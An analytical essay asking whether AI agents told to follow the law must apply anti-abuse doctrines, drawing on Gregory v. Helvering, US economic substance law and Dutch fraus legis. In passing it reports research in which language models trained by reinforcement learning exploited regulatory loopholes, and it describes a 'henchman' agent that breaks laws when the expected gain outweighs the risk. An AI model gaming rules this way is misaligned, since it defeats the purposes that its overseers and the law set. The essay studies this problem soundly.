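# Judicial anti-abuse doctrines as part of the law an AI agent must follow

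## What is an AI agent asked to do when it is told to follow the law?

Anti-abuse doctrines are legal principles that deny people an advantage they gained by complying with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Courts in many countries apply them, most often in tax cases. They matter for artificial intelligence because some legal scholars now propose that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own, should have to follow the law. If courts already look past the wording of a rule, an agent that attends only to the wording may not be fully following the law. An agent's duty to follow the law would then include some of what is usually called the spirit of the law.

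Suppose a company has sold a factory at a gain of $10 million and tells its AI agent to cut the tax bill. The tax code lets companies subtract losses on property from their gains. On Monday the agent sets up two subsidiaries, one of them in a country that does not tax such gains. It lends them money and passes a bundle of securities from one to the other and back to the parent, at prices within the range the code permits. By Friday the money and the securities are back where they started. One of the transfers has given the company a $10 million loss to set against its gain, and the matching gain sits abroad, untaxed. Apart from the tax saving, the transactions have produced only fees. Yet every step really happened, every document carries its true date, the tax return discloses all of it, and the agent can cite a provision for each step.

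This is tax avoidance, because the agent reduced tax by arranging real, disclosed facts. If it had backdated the loan or hidden the foreign subsidiary, it would have committed tax evasion, which is a crime that involves concealing or falsifying facts. An agent told to follow the law must refuse to evade tax, however that instruction is read. The circle of securities is a harder case, because the company can argue that its agent found a lawful saving while the tax office argues that the code never offered one.

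### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what such an agent should be in *Law-Following AI*. They want agents that are loyal to their principals (the people or bodies they act for) "but only within the bounds of the law". A law-following AI, in their sense, refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to a lawful end, even when its user wants it to. Cutting a tax bill is a lawful end, so whether the agent in the invented case should refuse depends on whether the means are legal.

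They contrast this design with what they call an AI henchman, an agent that is just as loyal but weighs the risk of breaking a law against the gain. A henchman may still obey many laws. Their example is a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would ruin the trip. Faced with the circle of securities, a henchman would estimate how likely an audit is and what a lost dispute would cost, and go ahead if it expected a net gain. A law-following agent has to ask whether the company is entitled to the deduction at all, however unlikely an audit is.

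Earlier scholars who imagined law-abiding machines mostly pictured programmers translating a small, fixed set of legal rules into code before the machine went into use. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this picture obsolete, because these models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and look up new ones as they appear. A machine that follows coded rules can only check whether the listed conditions are met, while an agent that reads the statute, its drafting history and the case law has, in principle, the same materials a judge would use to work out the rule's purpose.

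AI researchers have long discussed "value-alignment", which means giving agents moral constraints that users cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues think law has the better claim to come first, though they do not reject value-alignment. Elected legislatures make law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts exist to settle disputes about what it means. A developer's moral views have none of these advantages. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the uproar in early 2024 when Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had adjusted to show more diverse people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

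The core of the proposal covers constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Tax law is not on that list, and the question of which laws an agent should have to follow remains open. O'Keefe and colleagues also don't settle how an agent should read the laws that do bind it, though they recognize that it might offer a "rationalization" of what its principal wants instead of making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation. The agent in the tax case, which cites a provision for every step, could be doing that or it could be doing honest legal work, and its list of provisions would look the same in either case.

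Developers already tell their AI systems to follow the law, so the problem does not depend on future statutes that might require law-following agents. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, which tells the models to comply with applicable laws. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell how well the models do so. That instruction does not specify whether "comply" refers to the text of a provision or to everything a court would use in applying it.

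### Textualist or purposivist?

In August 2025, more than forty scholars of law, computer science and neighbouring fields met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. The resulting report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), includes the blunt question "Should an LFAI [law-following AI] be a textualist or a purposivist?" A textualist interprets a statute mainly by the ordinary meaning of its words, while a purposivist interprets it mainly by its purpose. The report, which was not meant to record a consensus, does not answer the question and treats it as a design decision that somebody will have to make openly.

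The question comes up there in a discussion of automated enforcement. The participants had been considering what would happen if software checked every website for compliance with the European Union's data protection rules. Rules that authorities rarely enforce would suddenly be enforced in places where the legislators never meant them to apply. An agent that considered the purpose of those rules would be more lenient than one that read them literally. In the tax shelter case, considering the purpose would presumably make the agent stricter, because the literal wording favours the company. So one cannot choose between the two methods by deciding how strict an agent ought to be.

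*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider project of using law to guide AI systems, lists the related open problem of what would help AI systems obey "both the letter and spirit of the law". The wording suggests that letter and spirit are two separate targets, which seems to leave a developer with an unpleasant choice.

If a developer binds an agent only to the letter of the law, the agent will find gaps, because no legislature foresees everything, and a capable agent will find many. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated social settings, each with its own regulations, and trained language models in them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The models found strategies that technically complied with the regulations but defeated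 their aim, and existing safeguards did little to stop them. Many of the regulations were historical ones with loopholes that people had already found and closed. According to the forum post *Can we rely on law*, which discusses the experiment, the models rediscovered 61.25% of those loopholes without being prompted to look for them.

Liu and colleagues show what optimisation leads to when formal compliance is the only constraint on it. Because the models in the experiment were optimising for a reward, the result does not show what a model would do if its developers had trained it to follow the law and it treated the law's purpose as part of what it had to follow.

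It is also unclear whether loophole-finding software finds gaps in the law itself. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype, intended to help legislators test new laws, that simulates taxpayers' moves under formalised tax rules and characterises the avoidance schemes that emerge. Each result depends on a legal interpretation that someone must choose before the simulation starts, which the paper regards as a feature of legal decision-making rather than a flaw in the tool. That seems right. It also implies, though the paper does not say so, that a scheme that works under a literal formalisation is a gap in that formalisation, and is a gap in the law only if a court would read the provision the same way.

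If the developer instead tells the agent to enforce the spirit of the law, the agent may impose duties that nobody enacted. It might refuse to claim an ordinary deduction for pension contributions because it judges that profitable companies ought to pay more tax. An agent in a government office might turn down an applicant who meets every condition for a benefit because it judges that the benefit was meant for somebody poorer. In both cases the agent replaces a rule that a legislature passed with its own view of fairness. This would also defeat the main reason for preferring law to developers' values, because the agent would be applying those values under the name of the law's spirit.

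The objection is a good one, but it conflates two meanings of "spirit". The first is statutory purpose, which is the aim that courts find in legal sources such as a rule's text, structure and legislative history. The second is the wider spirit, which is whatever fairness or the public good would require beyond any purpose those sources support. If the code and its history show that the loss deduction exists to tax companies on what they have really gained, an agent that refuses to claim the circular loss is relying on statutory purpose. An agent that refuses to claim the pension deduction is relying on the wider spirit, and only that refusal plainly adds a duty that nobody enacted.

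### The argument

Given that distinction, one can argue that an agent told to follow the law has already been told to respect the law's purpose. This argument is reconstructed from existing work, but none of the works above combines its parts in this form.

1. A law-following agent must follow the law.
2. The law includes doctrines that courts have made or that they apply, as well as the words of statutes.
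3. Some of these doctrines make statutory purpose a condition of legal effect: whoever meets a rule's words while defeating its purpose does not get the advantage that the rule offers.
4. So letter-only compliance, which treats an action as lawful because it satisfies the literal words of the relevant rule, whatever the rule is for, is not full compliance.

The first premise is the proposal itself. The same literature supports treating judge-made doctrine as part of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues list case law among the authoritative sources of law, alongside constitutions, statutes and regulations. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter piece for general readers, describes the law that agents should follow as the product of democratic government "interpreted by our courts". Neither text draws the conclusion about purpose, but it is hard to accept their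 account of the sources of law and still exclude the judgments that deal with abuse.

The premise about purpose draws on *Can we rely on law*, which examines how legal systems cope with loopholes. The paper mentions, among other devices, appeals to a rule's underlying purpose and statutes that let courts recompute the tax on avoidance schemes. In the paper, authorities use these devices after somebody has exploited a gap. According to the argument examined here, the agent should apply such doctrines when it prepares the company's return, because any doctrine a court will apply to that return is already part of the law.

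If this argument works, the developer's choice is much less stark. An agent that claims the circular loss has made a legal mistake, whatever one thinks about fair taxation. The instruction still does not cover the wider spirit of the law, so the argument does not justify refusing to claim the pension deduction.

The argument is arguably weakest where it moves from legal effect to compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally define violating the law as acting against duties that the law imposes, but a doctrine that withholds an advantage need not impose any duty. The company is free to send its securities round in a circle, provided that it pays tax as though it had not. In the invented case, the problem is the tax return, because the company has a duty to report the correct amount and the circular loss does not reduce it. The argument therefore works only where the law imposes a relevant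 duty, as tax law does here. Where a rule only offers a benefit, and nobody has to declare that they are entitled to it, an agent might lose the benefit for its principal without breaking any law, and "not full compliance" would be too strong a description.

The remaining premises also need testing. The evidence on whether courts make purpose a condition of legal effect comes from the American tax cases, the Dutch doctrine of fraus legis ("fraud on the law"), and the EU principle against abuse of rights. A critic may accept everything those cases decide and still deny that the doctrines are part of the statute an agent has to follow, so the argument must also address whether they interpret a statute or override it. The move to full compliance depends on what the doctrines require before any court has ruled, since a judgment may take years and the agent must act before then. It also depends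 on how an agent should predict what a court will do. It is uncertain which laws the duty to follow the law covers, and at what point purpose stops being part of them. Finally, even a valid argument might recommend an agent that nobody should want, if the doctrines leave people unable to know in advance what they owe, or one that nobody can build yet, if AI systems apply the doctrines badly.

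## How do American courts treat a transaction that fits the tax code's words but not its purpose?

American courts often deny the tax benefit. Since the 1930s, they have held that a taxpayer can meet every condition in a provision and still owe the tax if the transaction is not the kind Congress wrote the provision for. The leading case, and still the starting point for tax lawyers, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has recently taken a renewed interest in the economic substance doctrine, which Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) trace to *Gregory* in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*.

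### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, whose assets included 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. By 1928 United could sell the Monitor shares at a large profit, and Mrs Gregory wanted the money for herself. If United sold the shares and paid her the money as a dividend, United would owe tax on the gain and she would owe a further personal tax, called a surtax, on the dividend.

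The Revenue Act of 1928 seemed to offer a cheaper route. It let shareholders receive new shares without paying tax at that point if a company distributed them "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". Its broad definition of a reorganization covered any transfer of all or part of a company's assets to another company, as long as the transferring company or its shareholders controlled the other company immediately afterwards. Mrs Gregory followed that definition step by step.

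- On 18 September 1928 she had a new company, the Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware.
- Two or three days later (the judgments differ by a day) United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
- On 24 September Averill dissolved and handed her its only asset, the Monitor shares. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33.

Averill never did any other business, and nobody had meant it to.

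She reported the transfer to Averill as a reorganization, which would make her receipt of the Averill shares tax-free. When Averill dissolved, the law treated her as having exchanged those shares for the Monitor shares, so she could subtract the cost of the Averill shares from the value of the Monitor shares. She had paid $350,000 for her United shares, and she assigned $57,325.45 of that, about 16%, to the Averill shares because the Monitor shares made up that fraction of United's assets. That left a taxable gain of $76,007.88.

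Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, thinks the plan's other advantage mattered more. The income now counted as a capital gain, which Congress taxed at lower rates than dividends. Mrs Gregory could claim the lower rate for only about two thirds of the gain, because she had bought the rest of her United shares too recently.

The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, head of the tax authority, disregarded the Averill corporation. He taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend of the full $133,333.33, and demanded another $10,678.16 in tax.

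### From the Board of Tax Appeals to the Supreme Court

Mrs Gregory won at first. In *Gregory v. Commissioner*, Steenhagen (1932) ruled for her on behalf of the Board of Tax Appeals, the tribunal that then heard such disputes. He reasoned that Averill was a valid company, however short its life, and that Congress had laid down in detail how to tax what companies do. A statute drafted with that much care had to be read as "a literal expression of the taxing policy", which left judges only small gaps to fill. This is a respectable argument for following only the letter of the law, because when Congress takes the trouble to define a term, one may well think the definition expresses its choice.

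Judge Learned Hand (1934) reversed that decision for the federal appeals court in New York in *Helvering v. Gregory*, although he agreed with much of it. He wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". He held that Mrs Gregory's wish to avoid tax would have been irrelevant if she had done what Congress meant by a reorganization. He also accepted that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation.

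In Helvering v. Gregory, Judge Learned Hand accepted that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation, but he thought some room remains. The meaning of a sentence may be more than that of its separate words, he wrote, "as a melody is more than the notes", so the facts of a case can match the dictionary definition of every term in a provision and still fall outside what Congress meant to cover.

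Hand found the purpose of the reorganization rule in sources available to any lawyer. Congress had first enacted the definition in 1924, and the exemption existed, according to that year's committee reports, "in order that ordinary business transactions will not be prevented". In two earlier cases, courts had refused to treat a sale for cash and short-term notes as a merger, even though it literally met the statutory definition. Elsewhere in the 1928 Act, Congress had made tax treatment depend on a transaction's effect, for example by taxing some cancellations of shares as dividends if they were equivalent to dividends.

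Hand concluded that Congress wanted to spare businesses from tax when they divided or combined for reasons connected with running them. Averill was not created for any such reason. Hand did not ask whether someone in Mrs Gregory's position ought to pay more, which would have been a question about the wider spirit of the law.

He also thought that the Commissioner had gone too far in treating the steps as if they had never happened. Averill was a legal person, the Monitor shares really passed to it, and Mrs Gregory became its shareholder, but these steps were not a reorganization as the statute used the term. On this view the dividend consisted of the Averill shares, and she owed the same tax as the Commissioner had calculated.

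The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 7 January 1935. Justice Sutherland repeated that taxpayers have a right to reduce or avoid tax by lawful means. He wrote that the question was whether what Mrs Gregory had done, apart from her tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". The Court held that it was not, because a "plan of reorganization" meant a plan to reorganize a company's business, and her plan had nothing to do with the business of either company. Sutherland wrote that deciding otherwise would "exalt artifice above reality" and deprive the provision of any serious purpose.

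Sutherland tied this conclusion to words in the Act, but he also said that Mrs Gregory had carried out the whole operation according to the terms of the definition. The judgment could therefore mean that she failed a condition in the text, or that she met the text and lost anyway. Either way, an adviser who told a client after 1935 that meeting the definition was enough would have been wrong about the law, and an AI agent that gave the same advice would be wrong for the same reason.

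Likhovski (2004) argues in *The Duke and the Lady* that politics was one major factor in Hand's decision. In the weeks and months before it, newspapers and the public had been absorbed by revelations about tax avoidance among leading bankers and industrialists, including Andrew Mellon, a former Secretary of the Treasury. If Likhovski is right, Hand's legal reasons are no weaker, since anyone can check the committee reports and the earlier cases. But his account suggests that an agent reading the same sources in a calmer year might have predicted that Mrs Gregory would win, as she had before the Board only two years earlier.

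### The doctrines that grew out of the case

Later courts developed several doctrines for transactions like hers, and these overlap a great deal. The House Budget Committee's *Report 111-443* (2010) says that judges, the IRS and litigants often don't distinguish them clearly. But each gives a court a somewhat different reason to reject a tax claim, and an agent would need to know which one applied.

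Substance over form is the broadest of these doctrines. It bases a transaction's legal consequences on what the transaction really is, whatever the parties call it. Suppose an investor "lends" a company $1 million, but the company owes interest only in years when it makes a profit, and neither side expects it ever to repay the loan. A court may decide that the investor has really bought a share in the business. The company then loses its deduction for the interest, because the payments are dividends.

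The sham transaction doctrine covers two different situations. In a factual sham, the paperwork describes something that never took place, such as a sale of shares that the seller never owned. This is close to evasion and often is evasion. In an economic sham, the transaction took place as documented but had no real purpose apart from the tax result. Hand used the word in roughly this second sense when he said that Mrs Gregory's steps were real but were a sham if viewed as a reorganization.

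Under the step transaction doctrine, a court treats several formally separate steps as a single transaction and taxes the result. Courts have developed three tests for when they may do so:

- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the first step, somebody was already legally bound to take the later ones.
- **Interdependence:** the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.
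- **End result:** the taxpayer planned the steps from the start as parts of one scheme to reach a particular outcome.

The choice of test can decide a case. Mrs Gregory's steps would meet the interdependence and end result tests, because she set up Averill for six days only to get the Monitor shares out of United. They would probably not meet the binding commitment test, because she controlled both companies and could have changed her mind before Averill dissolved. A court that combined the steps would treat United as having given the Monitor shares directly to her, which is how the Commissioner taxed her. Hand reached the same tax bill without combining the steps.

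Under the economic substance doctrine, a court also accepts that the steps happened. It then asks whether, taken together, they changed anything an outsider could measure other than the taxpayer's federal tax. The House Budget Committee describes the doctrine as denying tax benefits from transactions that do not meaningfully alter the taxpayer's economic position. Courts often also ask about business purpose, meaning whether the taxpayer had in mind some useful reason for the transaction besides tax.

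### Coltec and the case against the doctrine

By the 2000s the courts of appeals disagreed about how to combine these two questions. Some required a taxpayer to show both an economic effect and a business purpose, others accepted either one, and still others weighed the two together. A company that had really changed its economic position, but only to save tax, could therefore win in one part of the country and lose in another.

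In 2004 a federal trial court questioned whether judges should use the doctrine at all. The case concerned Coltec Industries, a group of companies with asbestos liabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Substance Doctrine*, one company in the group gave another a $375 million promissory note and property worth $4 million. In return, the second company gave the first some of its own shares and took over the first company's future asbestos liabilities.

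The parties had set the value of the note to cover those liabilities, so the two roughly cancelled out and the shares were worth very little. The first company sold them for $500,000. For tax purposes, however, Coltec said the shares had cost $379 million, the combined value of the note and the property. It relied on a rule about contingent liabilities (debts that depend on uncertain future events) to leave the asbestos claims out of that figure, and so claimed a very large loss on the sale. The IRS disallowed the loss, and Coltec paid the tax and sued for a refund.

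The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Coltec in October 2004. TaxProf Blog's *Coltec Court Relies on Bankman & Coverdale in Rejecting IRS’s Tax Shelter Argument* quotes the ruling at length. The court thought people must be able to work out their taxes from clear rules enacted by Congress, and that unpredictable exceptions would damage public confidence even when judges made them for good reasons. It quoted a law professor, on whom the government itself had relied, who called the economic substance test "dizzyingly complex". It also noted that Congress had recently considered several bills to write the doctrine into statute and had passed none. The court concluded that Coltec had met all the statutory requirements and that using the doctrine against "mere compliance with the Code" would violate the separation of powers.

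This rejects the argument that AI agents must follow judicial anti-abuse doctrines about as directly as a judgment could. If the court was right, an agent complies fully with the tax code by following its text, and one that claimed Coltec's loss would have followed the law.

The appeals court set aside that ruling, along with a refund of $82,803,049. Judge Dyk (2006), writing for the court, accepted that the loss of about $378.7 million "fell within the literal terms of the statute", but ruled against Coltec because the transaction that gave the shares their high cost had no economic substance. The trial court could have ruled for Coltec without its constitutional argument, because it had also found, as the House Budget Committee notes, that the transaction did have economic substance.

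### What Congress enacted in 2010

Congress ended the disagreement between the courts of appeals in March 2010, when the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010* added section 7701(o) to the Internal Revenue Code. Congress put this tax doctrine in a health-care law because it expected the provision to help pay for wider insurance coverage. According to the IRS's *Notice 2010-62* (2010), the section applies to transactions from 31 March 2010 onwards.

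Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction, section 7701(o) now sets two conditions. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it apart from those effects. A sincere business motive or a real economic effect is no longer enough on its own.

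The section defines the doctrine by reference to the common law, meaning judges' decisions. It also defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions, so a taxpayer cannot escape the doctrine by dividing a scheme into steps that each look harmless.

The House Budget Committee gives the reasons in a text first written for an earlier version of the bill. It says taxpayers had been combining highly technical provisions to get results that Congress never contemplated. It thought courts had been right to supplement the rules with broader standards that protect the purpose of the legislation, because rules alone cannot specify the right answer for every transaction that somebody might devise. The committee wanted those standards to be clearer and more uniform. It also admitted that such doctrines "can be seen as at odds with an objective, rule-based system of taxation".

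Codification considerably weakens the trial court's objection in *Coltec* that judges were applying a test Congress had declined to enact. It also makes it hard for an agent to consistently follow only the letter of the tax code, because the code now includes section 7701(o), which refers readers to the case law.

But the section fits the argument less well in two respects. First, neither condition mentions statutory purpose. Hand and Sutherland asked what Congress was trying to do, whereas the two conditions concern the transaction's effects and the taxpayer's aims. These are decent indicators of abuse, but they can mislead, because Congress sometimes offers a tax benefit to encourage activity that would otherwise be unprofitable.

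Section 7701(o) also gives motive a role that *Gregory* did not. Sutherland was willing to disregard a tax motive if the reorganization was genuine. Under the section, a transaction with real economic effects can fail because the taxpayer's only purpose was to save tax.

Much therefore depends on the relevance threshold, the question of whether the doctrine applies to a transaction at all. The section leaves this question to the older case law, and litigants disagree about whether it is a separate step. A brief in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2024) argues that courts must settle it before they consider the two conditions. The committee did list some ordinary choices that it did not want to disturb, even when they are made largely for tax reasons. They include financing a business with debt or with shares, investing abroad through a foreign or a domestic company, and carrying out a corporate reorganization.

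That last item might appear to favor Mrs Gregory, but the committee added that meeting a specific provision's requirements does not settle whether a transaction has economic substance.

### Two losses of $10 million

The opening example shows how the conditions work. In it, a circle of securities gave a company a $10 million loss to set against its gain on a factory. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the loss would save $2.1 million. Suppose the fees are $150,000.

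Apart from the tax, the company ends the week with $150,000 less and no other change, which is not a meaningful change in its economic position. It also cannot name any purpose for the transaction other than saving tax. The transaction fails both conditions, though failing one would have been enough to lose the tax benefit. If the doctrine is relevant, as it very probably is here, the company owes the $2.1 million, has wasted the fees and may have to pay a penalty.

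An agent might try to repair the scheme by adding a currency trade while the money is abroad, with an expected profit of $180,000. After fees, the scheme would earn $30,000 before tax. Congress set no minimum return, but a company that relies on its expected profit must show that the profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit, both at present value. Here the $30,000 is about 1.4% of the benefit, which is very unlikely to be enough.

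Having the foreign subsidiary open a real warehouse would not help much either, because courts can separate a genuine business activity from an unrelated tax scheme attached to it. Nor would it help for the agent to write a memo saying that the company wanted to report higher earnings to its shareholders. That purpose does not count if the earnings rise only because the tax bill falls.

Suppose now that the company also owns a packaging firm, which it bought for $16 million (still its cost for tax purposes) and which loses $1 million a year. An unconnected competitor that could run the firm more cheaply buys it for $6 million. The company again has a loss of $10 million and a tax saving of $2.1 million, but this time it has given up a money-losing business and received $6 million in cash. The sale clearly changes the company's economic position. It also clearly has a non-tax purpose, because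 the company would have had good reason to sell even if it had never made a gain on the factory.

The agent might advise closing the sale in December, so that the loss falls in the same tax year as the gain. The outcome of the example doesn't depend on this timing, which is the sort of arranging Hand thought anyone was free to do.

Both tax returns could show the same $10 million loss on property. To tell them apart, the agent has to look at what the company owned before and after the transaction, and at why the company wanted it.

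## What is fraus legis, and how do courts apply it?

Fraus legis, Latin for "fraud on the law", is a doctrine that forbids following a law's words while circumventing its meaning. It is used in civil-law systems such as those of Spain and the Netherlands, which rely on written codes. The doctrine fits the argument about AI agents more closely than section 7701(o) does, because a Dutch court can apply it only if a transaction's result conflicts with the purpose of the tax law.

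The classic definition of fraus legis comes from the Roman jurist Paulus, in the Digest, the sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing. He wrote that a person who does what a law forbids acts against the law, while a person who keeps to its words but evades its meaning acts in fraud of it. In the next passage, his contemporary Ulpian describes fraud on the law as doing something the lawmaker did not want but did not forbid. According to Marchal's *Artikel 31*, a commentary on Dutch tax law, Roman law treated this as impermissible too.

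In the second half of his sentence, Paulus describes complying with only the letter of the law, but he does not say there what should happen to someone who does so.

Article 6(4) of the Spanish Civil Code treats an act as fraud on the law if it relies on the text of one rule to reach a result prohibited by the legal system or contrary to it. The rule that the person tried to evade still applies. Teaching material from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, presents this alongside article 6(3), under which acts that directly breach a mandatory or prohibitive rule are normally void.

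Suppose a statute limits a tenant's deposit to one month's rent. A landlord takes one month's deposit and also makes the tenant "lend" him five months' rent, repayable when the tenant leaves. The landlord can point to the law of loans, which allows him to borrow money. Under a provision like article 6(4), a court could apply the deposit limit to the loan, and the landlord would have to return the excess.

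This helps with a weak step in the argument about AI agents, from losing an advantage to breaking the law. If the evaded rule still applies, so do the duties it imposes. An agent that collected the five months' rent for the landlord would have broken the deposit limit, not merely failed to obtain a benefit. Spain took the same approach to tax. Palao Taboada's *Fraude a la ley tributaria* explains that, from the end of 1963, Spain's General Tax Law contained a clause against fraud on tax law, which applied the law that the taxpayer had tried to evade.

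### Three days before death

The Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, adopted the Dutch tax doctrine in a judgment of 26 May 1926, without an article of this kind to base it on. Somebody had given away a sum of money in return for periodic payments. If the payments had run until the giver's death, the gift would have been taxable under the Succession Act. The parties therefore agreed that the payments would end three days before the giver's death.

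The Hoge Raad found that the three days served no interest except defeating the tax, and that in practice such payments were equivalent to payments for life. It held that the tax was due because the parties' legal position came so close to the one the statute taxed that leaving it untaxed would disregard the statute's object and purpose.

A year earlier, the Dutch parliament had passed an Act against avoidance of income tax and several other taxes, but not succession tax. According to Marchal, the government's draft would have disregarded legal acts that prevented a tax from applying "in accordance with its purpose". Parliament removed those words because it thought they went too far. The judges then relied on purpose themselves in succession tax, where parliament had given them no such power. The statutory power still exists, but the authorities have not used it since 1987 because fraus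 legis turned out to be broader and less cumbersome.

### The two requirements

The doctrine took its modern form in a judgment of 21 November 1984. When someone buys a bond between two interest dates, the price includes the interest that has built up. Dutch law at the time let the buyer deduct that amount and taxed the full interest payment when it arrived. The taxpayer had decided to move to Belgium, and before leaving he bought a large number of bonds so that he could deduct the built-up interest in the Netherlands and receive the payments after he had stopped being taxable there.

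The Hoge Raad agreed with the lower court that he could not have the deduction. Since then the tax authority has had to establish two things:

- **Motive:** avoiding tax was the decisive reason for the transaction.
- **Conflict with purpose:** the result is contrary to the object and purpose of the statute.

Motive is a question of fact, and if the taxpayer disputes the alleged motive, the tax inspector has to make it plausible. If a transaction was bound to lose money apart from the tax saving, courts presume that tax was the decisive reason unless the taxpayer shows another reason that was more than incidental. In a 1982 case, a man had bought bonds yielding 5.5% a year with credit that cost him 8.4%. The presumption has limits, though. In 1988 the Hoge Raad considered a life insurance arrangement that would pay off, tax aside, only if a 47-year-old man died within ten years. The probability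 was 7.03%, and the court thought this was high enough to matter to somebody buying life insurance.

Whether a transaction conflicts with a statute's purpose is a question of law. Judges usually answer it from the statute's history and the way its provisions fit together, the same kinds of sources Hand used in *Gregory*. The Hoge Raad has also developed a practical test for deductions. A conflict generally exists if the taxpayer could claim the deduction more or less without limit and whenever he liked, because he could then decide for himself how much income to be taxed on.

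The circle of securities from the opening example would very probably fail on both points. It would lose money without the tax saving, so a court would presume the motive, and the company could repeat it whenever it had another gain to cover. The sale of the packaging firm differs on both points, partly because the company can sell the firm only once.

Leaving tax planning to an agent can make a company's motive harder to defend. In a 1995 case, the court ruled against the taxpayer partly because the transaction had carried out tax advice. A company that told its agent to cut its tax bill, and then carried out whatever the agent designed, would create similar evidence against itself.

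Van Apeldoorn (2025), in *Het motiefvereiste bij de bestrijding van fiscale wetsontduiking*, traces a century of argument among Dutch lawyers about whether motive should matter at all. Critics object that two taxpayers who do the same thing can owe different amounts of tax because their motives differ. Defenders mostly appeal to legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law demands of them. They argue that a taxpayer who acts for ordinary reasons should be able to rely on the wording of the law, and that only someone who set out to avoid tax should bear the risk that a court will look past it. Van Apeldoorn thinks nobody has properly explained why the tax avoider should bear that uncertainty, and sees no good argument against dropping the motive requirement.

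As long as the requirement stands, the argument about AI agents needs a qualification. Under this doctrine, a Dutch taxpayer does not lose the advantage merely by defeating a rule's purpose. A company that reaches the same result for real business reasons may keep the advantage.

### Ignoring an act or substituting another

If both requirements are met, the court can ignore the abusive act or replace it with a different one. Both are forms of recharacterisation, in which the court applies the law to the situation that would have existed without the abusive steps. In the 1926 judgment, the court in effect replaced payments that stopped three days before death with payments until death, and taxed those. If a company has sent money round in a circle to produce a deduction, the court can ignore the circular payments when it calculates the tax.

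Marchal calls fraus legis a last resort, available only after interpretation has failed to achieve the statute's purpose. In 1961, for instance, the tax authority invoked the old anti-avoidance Act in one dispute, but the Hoge Raad reached the result the authority wanted by interpreting an ordinary tax provision instead.

Fraus legis therefore lets courts go beyond what a statute's words can mean. Hand could read "reorganization" narrowly in *Gregory* because the word can bear a narrower meaning. It is much harder to find a meaning of "until death" that includes "until three days before death". Van Apeldoorn describes the doctrine as letting the authorities apply a statute in a way that conflicts with its clear wording. Whether that still counts as interpretation is disputed, but an agent that relied only on the best reading of the words would get some Dutch cases wrong.

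### The Hunkemöller loan

Most recent cases concern interest on loans used in takeovers. Investors who buy a company often prefer to put in part of their money as a loan, because interest is normally deductible and dividends are not. The Hoge Raad has long accepted that businesses may choose between debt and shares for tax reasons.

In 2011 a French consortium led by the private equity firm PAI bought Hunkemöller, a Dutch chain of lingerie shops. According to the tax publisher Nextens, it used a shareholder loan of €61.4 million. The interest would have come to €8.1 billion over the full term, about 130 times the loan, because the company owed interest on its unpaid interest. The shops were profitable, but the interest turned their profit into a loss for tax purposes.

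The Amsterdam appeal court called the loan "useless" and refused the deduction. The Hoge Raad upheld that decision on 16 July 2021. The takeover itself was real, but according to a case note published by the law firm Clifford Chance, the court objected to legal acts that were unnecessary for the taxpayer's aims and that only the decisive tax motive could explain.

The arrangement conflicted with the statute's purpose because it was what Dutch lawyers call profit drainage. According to a summary of the judgment by the tax advisory firm KPMG Meijburg (2021), the corporation tax statute does not allow a company to escape the tax arbitrarily and continuously by combining the profits of a business with artificially created interest. Companies are in principle free to choose how they finance themselves, but this one had exceeded the limits of that freedom.

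### When the statute already has an anti-abuse rule

A detailed statutory rule against an abuse lets an agent avoid these questions only in some cases. In Dutch law, Article 10a of the Corporate Income Tax Act restricts interest deductions on certain loans from affiliated lenders, but lets the borrower keep the deduction if it can show business reasons for the loan. On 16 January 2026, after the EU's Court of Justice had answered its questions in *X BV*, the Hoge Raad used this article to disallow interest on a loan from a Belgian finance company, as KPMG Meijburg's *Hoge Raad* (2026) reports.

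Courts can still refuse a deduction that satisfies article 10a. The "Spectacles" case concerned another takeover from 2011, of an optical company. Nextens names the company as Hans Anders and puts the disputed interest for that year at €4 million. According to KPMG Meijburg's *Dutch Supreme Court renders judgment in long-running proceedings on acquisition loans* (2025), investors put money into a Luxembourg company in return for certificates, and the Luxembourg company lent it to the Dutch holding company that made the purchase. The Luxembourg company owned all the shares in the Dutch one, so article 10a covered the loan. But none of the investors held a large enough stake to count as affiliated. The courts concluded that nobody had diverted the money within the group, and the loan passed the business-reasons test.

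The company still lost, because the appeal court found that the interest deduction was the decisive reason for arranging the takeover in this way and that the loan served no other purpose. On 5 September 2025 the Hoge Raad upheld the refusal of the deduction. PwC's *Supreme Court clarifies* (2025) explains that a taxpayer can respect the purpose of article 10a and still conflict with the purpose of the Act as a whole. The court made one exception, for a loan that passes the article 10a test and comes from a company acting as a real financial hub for its group.

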